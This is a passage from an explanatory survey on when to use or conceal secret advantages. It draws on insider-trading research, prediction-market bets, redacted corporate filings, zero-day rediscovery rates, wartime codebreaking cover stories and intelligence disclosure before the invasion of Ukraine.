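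If miscalculation is the problem, help with the reasoning should also improve play. It seems to have done so in Düsseldorf, although the evidence is weaker for the high fee. Jacquemet and Koessler gave their players the rules and the payoff tables but didn't show them how each move would affect their later payoffs. Showing them would be a fairly direct test. If informed players in Hide still leaked after seeing how much each leak would lose them in later rounds, temptation would be the better explanation.

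## Field data: insiders, companies and software flaws

Insider traders, companies and intelligence agencies can lose far more by giving a secret away than players in a laboratory, who lose a few cents. They also leave records that researchers can compare with the models. Most of these records cover only secrets that eventually came out, so they probably leave out the people who kept their secrets best.

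### How insiders trade

When the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sues someone for insider trading, it usually states in its complaint when the person learned the secret and what they bought. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta (2024), in *Legal Risk and Insider Trading*, collected 530 SEC investigations, covering more than 6,500 trades in 975 companies between 1995 and 2018. Between the tip and the public announcement, the share price moved by an average of 49% if the secret was a merger and 18% if it was the company's earnings. The median trader made about $95,000.

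The insider in Kyle's model hides among other people's orders and spreads his trades over the time available, and most real insiders did something similar. In *Becker Meets Kyle* (2019), an earlier version of their paper covering 453 cases, Kacperczyk and Pagnotta found that the median trader had 13 days between the tip and the announcement and waited two days before trading. About four in five traded on more than one day. The median trader in this group spread his orders over 71% of the time he had and put about as much money into the second half of his trading period as into the first.

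The other fifth traded on a single day, which may have been reasonable because they traded smaller amounts and so had less reason to worry about moving the price. Insiders who knew about a merger, which might be announced at any moment, also spread their orders less than those who knew about earnings, which come out on a fixed date. The models predict this, since an insider who may soon lose his advantage should use more of it right away. Age, sex and profession made almost no difference.

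Insiders also seem to choose days when uninformed people trade a lot. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta (2019) drew this conclusion in *Chasing Private Information* after finding unusually high trading volume on the days when insiders traded. The gap between buying and selling prices was 10% narrower for shares and 20% narrower for options on those days, although dealers are supposed to widen it when they fear an informed trader.

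These insiders had all been caught, but some legal traders with valuable private information have to disclose their trades. Under the US rules then in force, an investor who bought more than 5% of a company and wanted to influence its management had to file a report within ten days, listing every trade of the previous 60 days. Fos and Pierre Collin-Dufresne used these reports in *Do Prices Reveal the Presence of Informed Trading?* The share price rose about 6% more than the market around the filing, so the investors knew something valuable. They too traded on days when the shares were easier to trade, and they often posted an offer and waited for someone to accept it.

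Kenneth Ahern studied insiders whose information was about to become public and found the opposite, that trading was more expensive when they were active. The two results are compatible if insiders wait until many others are trading only when they have time to do so.

### Traders who fear prosecution

Kyle's model leaves out legal penalties, but they are easy to add. In the one-round example from the section on trading, an insider who knows that a share is worth $10 more than its price buys 1,000 shares. If he expects a penalty that grows with the square of his order, averaging $5,000 for 1,000 shares and $1,250 for 500, and the market makers know this, he buys about 540 shares. The price then moves 23% of the way to the true value on average, instead of half.

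Kacperczyk and Pagnotta use a penalty of this form in a two-round model. The model predicts that an insider who faces more legal risk will trade less and do a larger share of his trading early, because without the risk he would trade most heavily near the deadline.

They tested this on two changes in legal risk. The first was a 2014 appeals court ruling, *United States v. Newman*, which narrowed the law in a way that mattered most to people who had heard a secret second-hand. Those people then traded more boldly, and the amount they traded rose by about 0.3 standard deviations. The second was the arrival of Preet Bharara, a federal prosecutor in Manhattan with a strong record against insiders. Insiders in his district cut their share of trading by about 67% on a standardised measure. They also acted on more valuable secrets than insiders elsewhere, as expected if each trade had become riskier.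 The timing of trades moved as predicted in both tests, but the effect was statistically clear only after the court ruling.

On average, the price had moved at most 40% of the way to its eventual level by the time these insiders finished trading. In Kyle's model, an insider who trades continuously moves the price all the way. Fear of prosecution probably explains part of the difference, since prices reflected less of the insiders' information when the legal risk was high.

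### The insiders nobody caught

Patel and Putniņš (2021), in *How much insider trading happens in stock markets?*, estimated how many insiders trade without being caught. Suppose three mergers in every hundred lead to a prosecution. Insiders may have traded ahead of only those three, or ahead of twenty and been caught 15% of the time. Patel and Putniņš separated these possibilities with two equations, one for whether insiders trade and one for whether the authorities catch them. This works only if some factors affect trading but not detection, or the reverse, so the estimates depend on choosing those factors well.

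From 453 cases prosecuted between 1996 and 2016, they estimated that insiders trade ahead of one in five mergers and one in twenty quarterly earnings announcements, and that the authorities catch about 15% of them. The odds of detection rose over the period, to as much as 30% for earnings announcements in 2016. Insider trading became less common after 2010, when the SEC began its whistleblower programme.

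Insider trading is more likely to be detected when price or volume jumps unusually before an announcement. The insiders in court records are therefore probably clumsier than the rest, and the records are likely to understate how well insiders hide. For the same reason, Kacperczyk and Pagnotta regard their estimates of the effect of legal risk as a lower limit. They found that even insiders whom exchanges, brokers and industry regulators had reported, probably because their trading looked odd, became more careful when the legal risk rose.

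The bias is in the opposite direction for price movements. If sharp price rises attract investigators, prosecuted trades will seem to move prices more than insider trades usually do.

### Anonymous bets on secret events

Prediction markets let people bet on future events. On Polymarket, the best-known one, anyone can see every bet, but the accounts are anonymous, so researchers have to guess which bettors had inside information.

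On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, by Mitts and Ofir, reports that one account placed its first bet on a strike 71 minutes before the news broke, when the market price implied a 17% chance, and made about $553,000. Betting late makes sense in Kyle's framework, because it leaves others little time to learn from the bet.

Mitts and Ofir screened two years of Polymarket data for bets that looked informed. They scored each account in each market on the size of its bets (compared with other people's and with its own), its timing, its profit and how one-sided it was. The screen flagged 210,718 account-market pairs, which won 69.9% of the time and made about $143 million more than expected. Because profit was one of the criteria, the flagged accounts were bound to win more often than others, so the win rate alone can't show that they had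 secrets. Mitts and Ofir say they can't rule out coincidence but consider the patterns unusual enough to deserve serious scrutiny.

The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) reports a figure that avoids this difficulty, the win rate of long-shot bets, which it defines as bets of at least $2,500 at 35 cents or less on a contract that pays a dollar if it wins. If the prices were right, at most 35% of these bets should win, but in markets on military events 52% did. But many of the bets concern the same few events, so a few surprises could account for much of the excess.

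In a later analysis, *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security*, the group identified 152 accounts that bet on only one or two kinds of event, including military ones, and won at least three quarters of their long shots. Large professional traders and automated accounts appeared to follow their bets before the strikes on Iran in June 2025 and February 2026. This kind of leak is more dangerous than one through a rise in a share price, because a soldier who bets on an attack can win money while putting his own side at risk if the enemy is watching.

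### Companies that black out their contracts

Companies listed in the United States have to file their important contracts with the SEC, where competitors can read them, but the companies may black out (*redact*) certain terms. Anyone can then see that a company is hiding something and roughly what it concerns. This makes it easier to study the cost of informing rivals, which Verrecchia modelled in 1983.

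Verrecchia and Weber (2006), in *Redacted Disclosure*, argued that redacting contract terms should also widen the gap between a share's buying and selling prices, because investors who can't read the terms will worry about trading with someone who knows them. The company then has to weigh making its shares less attractive against keeping its competitors less informed.

Thompson, Urcan and Yoon, in *Do Companies Redact Material Information From Confidential SEC Filings?*, found that share prices took longer to absorb information after a company filed a redacted contract than after it filed a complete one. Insiders also traded more after redacted filings. This comparison is hard to interpret on its own, because a company with many secrets might redact more and have insiders who trade more even if the redactions did no harm.

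A 2019 rule change gives better evidence. Until then, a company had to apply to the SEC for permission to redact. According to KMK Law's *Procedures for Exhibit Redactions and Confidential Treatment Extensions*, new rules that April let companies redact without applying, as long as the information was not material to investors and would harm the company if competitors saw it. Companies then redacted more often, and insider trading after redacted filings became more pronounced, although prices did not become even slower to adjust. If the hidden terms were immaterial, insiders should have had little to gain from knowing them. Thompson and colleagues conclude that at least some of the terms matter to investors.

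Companies also keep quiet about bad news. *Undisclosed SEC Investigations* (2020) found that only 19% of companies under SEC investigation disclosed this at first. Silence tells investors little because most companies aren't under investigation and have nothing to announce, as in Dye's model. The unravelling argument, by contrast, predicts that investors will assume the worst about a silent company. Officers of the investigated companies used the secret, trading much more at the start of an investigation and earning unusually high returns, but independent directors did not.

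### Secrecy or a patent

In 2018, the accounting researcher Stephen Glaeser studied what companies disclose when the law protects their secrets better. US states adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act at different times, so he could compare companies that had just gained its protection with those that hadn't. He also used annual reports, which often mention that a company has trade secrets, to identify companies that relied on them. Companies that came to rely more on secrecy revealed less about their technology and more about other matters, such as their expected earnings. Overall, they became harder for investors to understand.

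Anton and Yao's theory, covered in the section on trading, predicts that companies patent small inventions and keep large ones mostly secret. Surveys can't easily test this because they seldom measure how valuable each invention is, but they do show that companies don't usually choose patents. In 1994, Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh asked 1,478 industrial research laboratories in the United States how they protected their inventions. In most industries, companies relied most on secrecy and on reaching the market first, and least on patents. Their reasons for not patenting included how easily rivals could design around a patent and how much it would reveal.

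Secrecy suits manufacturing processes better than products, because a competitor can buy a new product and take it apart but can't easily inspect the process inside a factory. In the terms of the section on timing, a secret process has higher stealth than a secret product feature.

### How long software flaws stay secret

A *zero-day* is a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. People who find one can report it, sell it or use it to break into computers, and its value to them depends largely on how long it stays secret. In Axelrod and Iliev's model, a secret's persistence is the chance that it still works a year later if unused.

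Some of the best data come from research by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart at RAND, a policy institute, announced in *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017). They obtained a private group's collection of 207 working attack methods, developed between 2002 and 2016, and checked which of the underlying flaws had since become public. The flaws stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years. In a given stockpile, someone else found about 5.7% of the flaws within a year.

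These two figures don't fit a constant yearly risk, since a constant 5.7% would give an average life of about 17 years. Part of the gap may arise because flaws can also disappear when programmers rewrite the code around them. Researchers who quote a rate have to state the period it covers, as Ablon stressed in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017). At a steady 5.7% a year, others would find about 0.5% of a stockpile in a month and 25% in five years.

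Ablon (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, cautions that the results apply only to similar collections. She compared private flaws with public ones, so she couldn't count flaws that a second group had also found and kept secret. Logan Brown, whose company Exodus supplies zero-days to law enforcement, told Motherboard that in his experience the average was closer to one year and the maximum was three.

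In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) examined more than 2,600 reported flaws and counted how often two separate parties had reported the same one. The rate was 12.7% overall, 10.8% for the Chrome browser and 21.9% for the Android phone system. These aren't yearly rates and can't be compared directly with RAND's. More than 60% of the repeat reports for Chrome and Android came within a month of the first. After that, the maker has often repaired the flaw, so nobody else can find it. Reported flaws may also be easier to find than those an intelligence agency keeps.

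The first version of that study gave higher rates for browsers, partly because it counted duplicates that Google's automated tests produced. It also suggested that flaws the US government kept secret and others rediscovered might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year. The revised version dropped the thought experiment behind that claim.

Axelrod and Iliev had used an earlier benchmark, that others rediscovered only 3–5% of flaws in Chrome and Firefox over three years. For stealth, the chance that a secret survives being used, they cited an average of 312 days before a zero-day attack was discovered. If the risk of discovery is constant, stealth is about 0.31 over a year.

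Tierney, Wilson and colleagues, in *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons*, give later figures from 233 flaws that came to light between 2014 and 2022. They measured each flaw's lifespan from the last major software update before its discovery, which understates the lifespan of any flaw older than that update. Flaws in the systems that run company networks lasted longest, about three years on average. Because flaws expire, they estimated that keeping at least five working tools would cost the Marines $125 million to $375 million over five years.

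The table applies each figure to the die example from the section on timing. In that example, the stakes each year equal the roll of a die, and a payoff next year is worth 0.9 times as much as one now. Stealth is 0.31 throughout.

| Source of estimate | Measure | Persistence | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axelrod and Iliev | 3–5% rediscovered in three years | 0.99 | Use on a 4 or more |
| RAND | 5.7% rediscovered in a year | 0.94 | Use on a 4 or more |
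| RAND | Average life of 6.9 years | 0.87 | Use on a 3 or more |
| Tierney and colleagues | Average life of about three years | 0.72 | Use on a 2 or more |
| Brown, in Motherboard | Average life of one year | 0.37 | Use on any roll |

The shorter a flaw's life, the less reason its holder has to save it. If persistence falls from 0.99 to 0.37, the secret loses about a fifth of its value if the holder adjusts his policy, and about 40% if he keeps waiting for a four.

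All these measurements predate the large-scale use of AI systems to search for flaws, so they are best read as history. In July 2025 Google announced that its AI agent Big Sleep had found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database, that only attackers had known about. One case doesn't give a rate, but it is the kind of event that persistence measures. Discoveries may also come in bursts. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that protects internet traffic, went unnoticed for about two years before two teams found it independently within days of each other. If many people adopt the same new search method, flaws that have been safe for years could all become unsafe at about the same time, and a holder who relied on the old averages would wait too long.

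### Keeping a flaw or reporting it

A government that finds a software flaw can keep it secret to spy on other countries, or tell the software's maker, who will repair it and so protect the government's own citizens. Axelrod and Iliev's model doesn't include this choice. In the United States, agencies make it through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under a charter that the White House published in November 2017, an agency that learns of a new flaw submits it to a board of several departments, which tries to agree on whether to report it and votes if it can't. Every year, the board reconsiders the flaws it has kept secret. Some flaws never reach the board, for example because the agency has promised a foreign partner or a supplier not to disclose them.

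According to Ablon's slides, the board weighs four groups of interests: defence against attacks, the needs of intelligence and law enforcement, the effects on business, and relations with other countries. The government reported disclosing 39 flaws in 2023, ten of which the board had first considered in earlier years. It didn't say how many it had kept secret.

The rate of rediscovery matters to this decision because a flaw that others will soon find is less useful to keep and more dangerous to leave unrepaired. Suppose that keeping a flaw is worth 10 a year to a government, and that an attacker who found it would do harm worth 100. If attackers find 5.7% of such flaws in a year, the expected harm is 5.7 and the government should keep the flaw secret. If they find 13%, the expected harm is 13 and it should report the flaw. RAND concluded from its low figures that stockpiling may be a reasonable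 option. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that if flaws last long enough and others rarely find them, even a board acting in good faith would seldom vote to report one.

Reporting a flaw doesn't protect everyone at once, because many people are slow to install the fix. *Most of 2023's Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days* (Schneier, 2024) quotes a joint advisory from the "Five Eyes" intelligence partners, according to which attackers have the most success with a flaw in the two years after it becomes public. But most of the flaws attackers used most often in 2023 were first used while still secret, compared with fewer than half in 2022. Reporting those flaws early would have helped, if any government had known about them.

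The calculation also depends on who finds the flaw next. If the maker finds and repairs it, the government loses only its own access. If a criminal or a rival state finds it, the public is exposed until somebody notices. A faster search by defenders or attackers therefore makes a kept flaw less valuable, but only a faster search by attackers necessarily makes keeping it more harmful. Studies of rediscovery mostly count flaws that became public, so they provide little evidence of how many were found by criminals or rival states.

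## Case histories: codebreaking, cyber weapons and declassified intelligence

Governments seldom explain why they keep a particular software flaw secret, but they have been more open about older secrets. The archives contain the rules Allied commanders followed when acting on intelligence from broken codes, and even an enemy's report on how one secret got out. They also document the use of cover stories, which most of the models leave out. In those models, the informed player hides a secret by using it less or by mixing in misleading moves, whereas wartime governments often used a secret heavily and gave the enemy another explanation for their success.

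### Sinking ships without revealing why

During the Second World War, codebreakers at Bletchley Park in England read German messages enciphered on the Enigma machine, along with many others. The Allies called the intelligence from the most important ciphers Ultra. Harry Hinsley worked at Bletchley and later became the official historian of British wartime intelligence. In his Cambridge talk *The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, Hinsley (1993) said that if the Germans had confirmed their suspicions that their messages were being read, they could have made their ciphers safe, though not easily.

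The British therefore wrote strict rules for using Ultra, and the U.S. War Department (1943) accepted them for American commanders. Before attacking a ship or land target that Ultra had revealed, a commander had to send out reconnaissance. His orders could not give the exact time, date or place of an enemy operation known from Ultra, and he could tell pilots only what they might have learned in some other way. A "momentary tactical advantage" did not justify any risk to the source.

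The rules also included the reason for this strictness, which was that exposure on one front would harm operations on all of them. A general in North Africa got the whole benefit of sinking an extra ship, but commanders everywhere would share the loss if the Germans changed their ciphers, so he would have taken too many risks if left to decide for himself.

The rules were looser for intelligence from easier codes, which commanders could use in day-to-day fighting as long as they disguised its source. In terms of the leakage-price model, the Allies charged their generals a higher price for leaks about the harder ciphers. The agreement also required each government to think carefully before acting on a discovery that the enemy was reading an Allied code, presumably because a sudden change of code could reveal how the government had found out.

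In the Mediterranean, the Allies used Ultra to attack the ships that supplied the German and Italian armies in North Africa. Hinsley said that at two or three stages of the war they sank 40% to 60% of the ships that sailed. Before each attack, a British aircraft or submarine had to sight the ship and send a signal that the enemy would intercept. The crew didn't know that their commanders had sent them to that spot on purpose.

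Invented numbers can illustrate how much the sighting helped. Suppose the Italians think there is a 5% chance that the British are reading their messages. If an attack with no prior sighting is ten times as likely when that is true, one such attack raises the probability to 34%. If an aircraft has flown over first, the attack might be only 1.05 times as likely, and the probability barely rises. But after 100 sinkings that each followed a sighting, the combined evidence would favour codebreaking by a factor of about 130, enough to raise the probability from 5% to 87%.

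So the cover story had to explain the total number of sinkings as well as each one. It did so because the Germans and Italians overestimated British forces. According to Hinsley, they assumed that the British had 400 submarines, when they had 25, and a huge reconnaissance force on Malta, when they had three aircraft there.

Ultra was harder to keep secret in the Atlantic. The British at first used it there to steer convoys away from German submarines (U-boats), so there was no attack for a reconnaissance flight to explain. The Germans saw only that they were finding fewer convoys even as they sent more U-boats to sea. The British told their pilots to claim, if captured, that Allied radar could detect a submerged U-boat from hundreds of miles away. They also let captured U-boat crews write home. When the Germans held an inquiry, their cipher experts insisted that Enigma was safe, and the inquiry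 blamed radar.

Hinsley (1992) said in his lecture *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* that U-boats sank an average of 282,000 tons of shipping a month in the four months before the British began reading naval Enigma regularly, and 120,000 tons a month in the six months after. He cited an estimate that reading Enigma saved about 350 ships in 1941.

The British could also read some of what their opponent believed, an advantage that no informed player in the models has. Bletchley had broken the ciphers of the Abwehr, the German secret service. The British caught the spies the Abwehr sent to Britain, used some to send back false reports, and read how the Abwehr received those reports. A side that can't check its opponent's beliefs in this way has to leave a wider margin of safety.

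Allies could also leak secrets. The British knew from Enigma decrypts that the Germans were reading Soviet ciphers, so anything they told Moscow might reach Berlin. They sent Moscow summaries anyway, starting a week after Germany invaded the Soviet Union, and said the information came from senior German officers through Switzerland. Churchill wanted to send more, but the officials who protected Ultra resisted. In 1943, without their knowledge, a Soviet agent at Bletchley was passing decrypts to the Soviet embassy, so the Soviets could tell where the summaries came from.

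The cover stories also misled historians. The British kept Ultra secret until the 1970s, so most earlier histories and memoirs described its results without giving their cause. A scholar collecting examples of successful concealment in 1960 would have missed one of the largest. As with insider traders, the best-kept secrets may be missing from the record.

No one can observe how the war would have gone without Ultra. Hinsley estimated in 1993 that it had shortened the war by at least two years and probably four. The British Academy's *Extract relating to military intelligence work* reports a lower estimate from him, of one to two years. He called such counterfactual reasoning difficult and even dubious, but thought historians couldn't judge Ultra's importance without it.

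### Coventry and *The Imitation Game*

On the night of 14 November 1940, German bombers killed 507 civilians in the English city of Coventry. In a popular story, Churchill knew about the raid from decrypted messages and let it happen to protect the source.

In *Myth*, McIver (2002) traces the story to three books from 1974 and 1976, which contradict each other. In one, written from memory, an intelligence officer telephones the city's name to Downing Street a few hours before the raid. In another, Churchill learns it two days ahead. In the third, an adviser tells him to leave the city to its fate.

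Gilbert (2008), Churchill's official biographer, gives a different account. Decrypts had shown by 12 November that a major raid was coming, but not where. Air intelligence listed five possible targets, all in or near London or on the Kent and Essex coasts. On 14 November, Churchill was leaving for the country when he read the latest report in his car. He turned back because he expected an attack on London, and spent the night on the Air Ministry roof waiting for it. Once German radio beams showed that Coventry was the target, the Air Ministry sent fighters to patrol over the city and bombers to attack the German airfields, and called in fire engines from the surrounding area.

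Some evidence had pointed to Coventry. A captured German pilot named it and Birmingham as targets, but analysts doubted him. McIver says a decrypt on 12 November mentioned a raid on Coventry, Wolverhampton and Birmingham, though nothing in it linked that raid to the major one. The British may have misread the evidence, but that is different from deciding to sacrifice a city. Both articles appeared in a magazine for admirers of Churchill, but Hinsley also found no substance in claims that Ultra was useful during the bombing of Britain in 1940.

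The film *The Imitation Game* (2014) dramatises a similar choice. The mathematician Alan Turing and his colleagues discover that U-boats are about to attack a convoy, and Turing persuades them not to warn it. He later promises a statistical system for deciding which attacks to stop. Wang quotes both scenes as the inspiration for his model of an opponent whose suspicion grows with each success. Jack Copeland, a biographer of Turing, objected in HuffPost that Turing had no say in how the Allies used decrypts. The film also shows a colleague begging Turing to save his brother, who is on the convoy, but the real colleague had no brother on the convoys.

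By Hinsley's account, the Allies steered convoys out of danger as a matter of policy and relied on the radar story to explain it, whereas the film suggests they protected the Enigma secret mainly by not acting on the intelligence. In the Mediterranean, however, they did have to leave alone any ship they couldn't arrange to sight first.

A cover story reduces the need for deliberate misses. With a limit of 1/3 in Wang's model, the informed player can succeed in one round out of three. If a cover story leads his opponent to leave half of his successful rounds out of her count, he can succeed in every second round and his apparent success rate will still be 1/3.

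### Publishing the Zimmermann telegram

In January 1917, Germany's foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, sent a coded telegram to his envoy in Mexico. If the United States entered the First World War, the envoy was to offer Mexico an alliance and help reconquering Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. British naval codebreakers, known as Room 40, intercepted the message and read most of it.

Publishing the Zimmermann Telegram might bring the United States into the war on Britain's side. But according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-Gram 001*, the British had to keep the Germans from learning that Room 40 had broken their codes. They also had to convince the Americans that the telegram was genuine without revealing that Britain was monitoring the US diplomatic cable, which the Germans had used to send it.

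The British began by waiting. Germany resumed unrestricted submarine warfare on 1 February, and London was betting that this would be enough to bring the Americans into the war, according to the BBC's *Why was the Zimmermann Telegram so important?*. If it had been, Britain would have gained its ally without risking the secret. The British were waiting to see whether they needed to use the secret at all, unlike Axelrod's player, who waits for higher stakes.

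*The Zimmermann Telegram*, an article in the US National Security Agency's journal, describes how Reginald Hall, the head of British naval intelligence, found a way to use the telegram while hiding how Britain had obtained it. The German embassy in Washington had forwarded the message to Mexico in an older code, because the Mexican mission didn't have the newer one. Hall got a copy of this version through a contact in the Mexico City telegraph office. Room 40, the British naval codebreaking unit, could read nearly all of the older code and was willing to lose access to it. The copy also carried a new date and heading, so anyone comparing texts would conclude that the leak had happened in the Americas.

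Britain gave the Zimmermann telegram to the US ambassador on 22 February. The Americans then found the coded original in Western Union's files in Washington, and an official at their London embassy deciphered it with Room 40's help. President Wilson could truthfully say that his own people had obtained and deciphered the message. The government released it to the press but refused to say where it came from, saying lives were at risk. Zimmermann admitted that he had written it, which settled most doubts, and the United States declared war a little over a month after publication.

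The German foreign ministry's investigation shows how the cover story looked to the Germans. The published text bore the date of the Washington version, 19 January, so the investigators judged that the newer code was safe. The text also had no gaps, and even "Arizona", which took four code groups, was complete. The investigators thought it improbable that anyone could have worked out so much of the older code from intercepted messages, so they suspected theft or treason. They noted that the Washington embassy had kept its codes in an old cabinet whose combination nobody had changed since 1902.

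These were reasonable inferences from evidence that the British had chosen for them. The investigators also focused on what the American government could have known. They reasoned that the Americans could not have been reading the newer code, because the announcement of submarine warfare had surprised Washington. They were right about the Americans, but the British had been secretly reading it.

*The Zimmermann Telegram* concludes that the United States would probably have entered the war eventually, but later. The cover story has also had a lasting side effect. *The Zimmermann telegram and Room 40* (2017), on a British government history blog, notes that some people still question the telegram's authenticity.

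### Cyber weapons and an export ban

Axelrod and Iliev apply their threshold model to four more recent decisions. They rate each one's stealth, its persistence and the stakes at the time.

Stuxnet was a computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It made centrifuges speed up in short bursts while the control panel showed nothing unusual, and it disabled about 1,000 of the plant's 5,000. It went undetected for 17 months and delayed the Iranian programme by perhaps six months. It then accidentally spread beyond its target, which exposed it and weakened the norm against industrial sabotage, but also alerted other countries to weaknesses in their own infrastructure.

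Iran attacked the oil company Saudi Aramco soon afterwards. The attack reached 30,000 workstations but not the systems that ran the oil business, and the company cleaned up within four days. The third case is the Chinese army's routine spying on American companies, which the victims often discovered.

The fourth case involves trade rather than a cyber weapon. In September 2010, Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler that had collided with a Japanese patrol ship near disputed islands. China abruptly halted its exports of rare earths, which are metals used in electronics and cars. It controlled 97% of the world's exports of them. Japan released the captain within three days. Japan, the United States and others then invested in production outside China. Axelrod and Iliev judge that China should have saved this power for a bigger dispute.

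| Case | Stealth | Persistence | Stakes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Fairly high | Low | Very high | Right to act at once |
| Saudi Aramco | Low | Not estimated | High | Right to act at once |
| Chinese spying | Moderate, perhaps high against some targets | Perhaps low | Modest | Explicable |
| Rare earths | Low | High | Too low | Premature |

Axelrod and Iliev write that the model "predicts" the use of Stuxnet, but they assigned all of these ratings after the event, and other ratings would have been reasonable. For example, they rate Stuxnet's persistence as low because the worm relied on four undiscovered software flaws. If it needed all four, it had about a 95% chance of lasting a year unused at the rediscovery rate for browser flaws that they cite elsewhere, and a 79% chance at RAND's rate. Its persistence is clearly low only at the average lifespan that the Marine Corps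 study gives for network flaws, which implies a chance of about 27%.

Judgements about the stakes are even more flexible. Iran and China both used something they were unlikely to be able to use again. Axelrod and Iliev presume that Iran's government felt an urgent need to show that it wasn't passive, and infer that the stakes were high. They see no reason why China's stakes in 2010 were greater than they would be in later disputes, but a Chinese official might have said that a territorial dispute with Japan was exactly the occasion to act. They offer two possible explanations for the spying, low persistence or high stealth, but have no measurements that would favour either.

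Later events disproved one claim in the rare-earth case, that China had lost its ability to coerce others in the same way. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute with the United States, China began requiring export licences for several rare earths, and within weeks some carmakers had to cut production. Japan had reduced its dependence on China since 2010, but China's advantage had largely survived being used. In the model, that means the advantage had high stealth, which lowers the threshold for acting. On that reading, China's move in 2010 was much less premature than it seemed.

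The model could make real predictions if someone estimated stealth and persistence beforehand for many secret advantages. It implies, for instance, that governments will use short-lived advantages in smaller disputes. But a test would have to include the advantages that governments held and never used, which they are least likely to reveal.

### Publishing intelligence before the invasion of Ukraine

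A government can also disclose a secret to influence people who don't yet believe it. In late 2021, US intelligence agencies concluded that Russia was planning a large invasion of Ukraine. The Biden administration privately warned Moscow and US allies, but it also made much of what it knew public. In December, the *Washington Post* reported an official estimate that up to 175,000 Russian troops might take part. On 3 February 2022, US officials said Russia was planning to film a staged Ukrainian attack as a pretext for invading. Russia invaded on 24 February.

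American officials hoped to deter Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, or at least to discredit Russia's excuses for it and prepare their allies. Russia might have traced each release back to its source, so the officials published their conclusions and held back most of the evidence. When a reporter asked the State Department's spokesman for proof of an alleged Russian plot to film a fake attack, he cited his own statement as the evidence.

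This protected sources but made the claims harder to believe, especially for governments that remembered the false American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003. French and German officials doubted that Russia would launch a full invasion. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, complained in January 2022 that the warnings were causing panic and hurting the economy. In 1917 the Americans could check a British claim against a telegraph company's files, but sceptics in 2022 had no similar way to check the warnings before Russia invaded.

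The releases did not deter Russia. William Burns, then director of the CIA, argued in a 2024 essay in *Foreign Affairs* that they had deprived President Putin of the false stories he would have used to justify the war. Burns was judging a policy he had helped to run. *Spy and Tell*, published the same year by David Gioe and Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, discusses both the promise and the dangers of such disclosures.

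The film plot shows why a disclosure's success is hard to measure. No film like the one officials described had any effect on events. The warning may have made it useless, or the Russians might never have gone through with it anyway, and the two cases look the same afterwards. The losses are just as hard to see, because if the Russians traced a source from the releases, they had no reason to say so.

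### Revealing weapons and sharing evidence

A secret weapon presents a similar choice. A weapon can't deter an enemy who doesn't know about it, but once he knows, he can prepare for it. In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), Brendan Green and Austin Long studied American decisions of this kind from the Cold War. They argue that the choice depends largely on two factors. A state has more reason to reveal a capability if it has others that could do the same job, or if the rival couldn't do much about it. In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, a weapon that the rival can't counter has high stealth, and having a substitute reduces the loss if the rival can counter it.

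A state can also reveal that it has a weapon without revealing how the weapon works. In August 1980, the US defence secretary, Harold Brown, announced that the United States could build aircraft that existing air defences would struggle to detect. But the Air Force kept its first stealth fighter secret until 1988.

International organisations can help governments expose others' secrets without revealing their own. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) studies this using intelligence about nuclear programmes. A government that discovers a hidden nuclear site may keep quiet because its evidence would reveal how it spies. If it can pass the evidence to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the agency can act on it without publishing it.

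Carnegie and Carson found that after the International Atomic Energy Agency improved its protection of secrets, governments shared more intelligence with it and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities. But other things that discourage nuclear programmes also changed in the 1990s, so the improvement can't explain the whole effect. Carnegie and Carson add that the arrangement gives influence to countries with good spies, because those countries choose which violations the agency hears about.

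The IAEA's dealings with North Korea show that it could make evidence believable without publishing it, but couldn't compel anyone to act on it. In February 1993, the agency showed its board American satellite photographs of suspected nuclear waste sites, and then demanded to inspect the sites. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### What to publish about terrorism

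A government can share intelligence within a small group, but information it publishes reaches its enemies as well as the public. Shapiro and Siegel (2010), in *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, ask when publishing does more good than harm. They criticise officials for usually treating anything that could help terrorists as dangerous to share, without considering what the public could do with the information.

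Shapiro and Siegel distinguish kinds of information by who could use it and how. The US government has captured more than a million documents that show how terrorist groups operate. Publishing them could help the groups find their own weaknesses, but Shapiro and Siegel would publish whenever outside researchers can make better use of the documents than the groups can. They think this is usually the case, because far more people study terrorist groups than think about strategy for them.

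Other information is useful for many purposes and dangerous only after someone analyses it. In 2003 Sean Gorman, a doctoral student, used public data to map the fibre-optic network of the United States and found its critical choke points. Terrorists might have wanted his results, but people trying to make the network more resilient to disasters wanted them too.

The hardest cases concern known weaknesses in particular targets. Government auditors published a series of reports on poor defences at commercial nuclear power plants, which helped overcome the industry's resistance to stricter security standards. Publishing such weaknesses can be worthwhile if they would otherwise go unfixed, but it mostly helps attackers if a private warning would have led the owners to fix them. Similarly, the need to publicise a software flaw depends on whether the maker is willing to repair it.

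In practice, officials have leaned towards secrecy. Shapiro and Siegel surveyed 186 American homeland security officials, and 67% said the use of "sensitive but unclassified" labels had increased since 2000, while only five people said it had decreased. They found respondents through the alumni network of a homeland security training centre, so the sample may not represent officials in general.

Private companies often know more than the government about the weaknesses of their own pipelines and power stations. Shapiro and Siegel cite an analysis for Congress which found that companies tell the government more if the law protects them from liability for what they report. But the same protection gives them less reason to repair the weaknesses they report.
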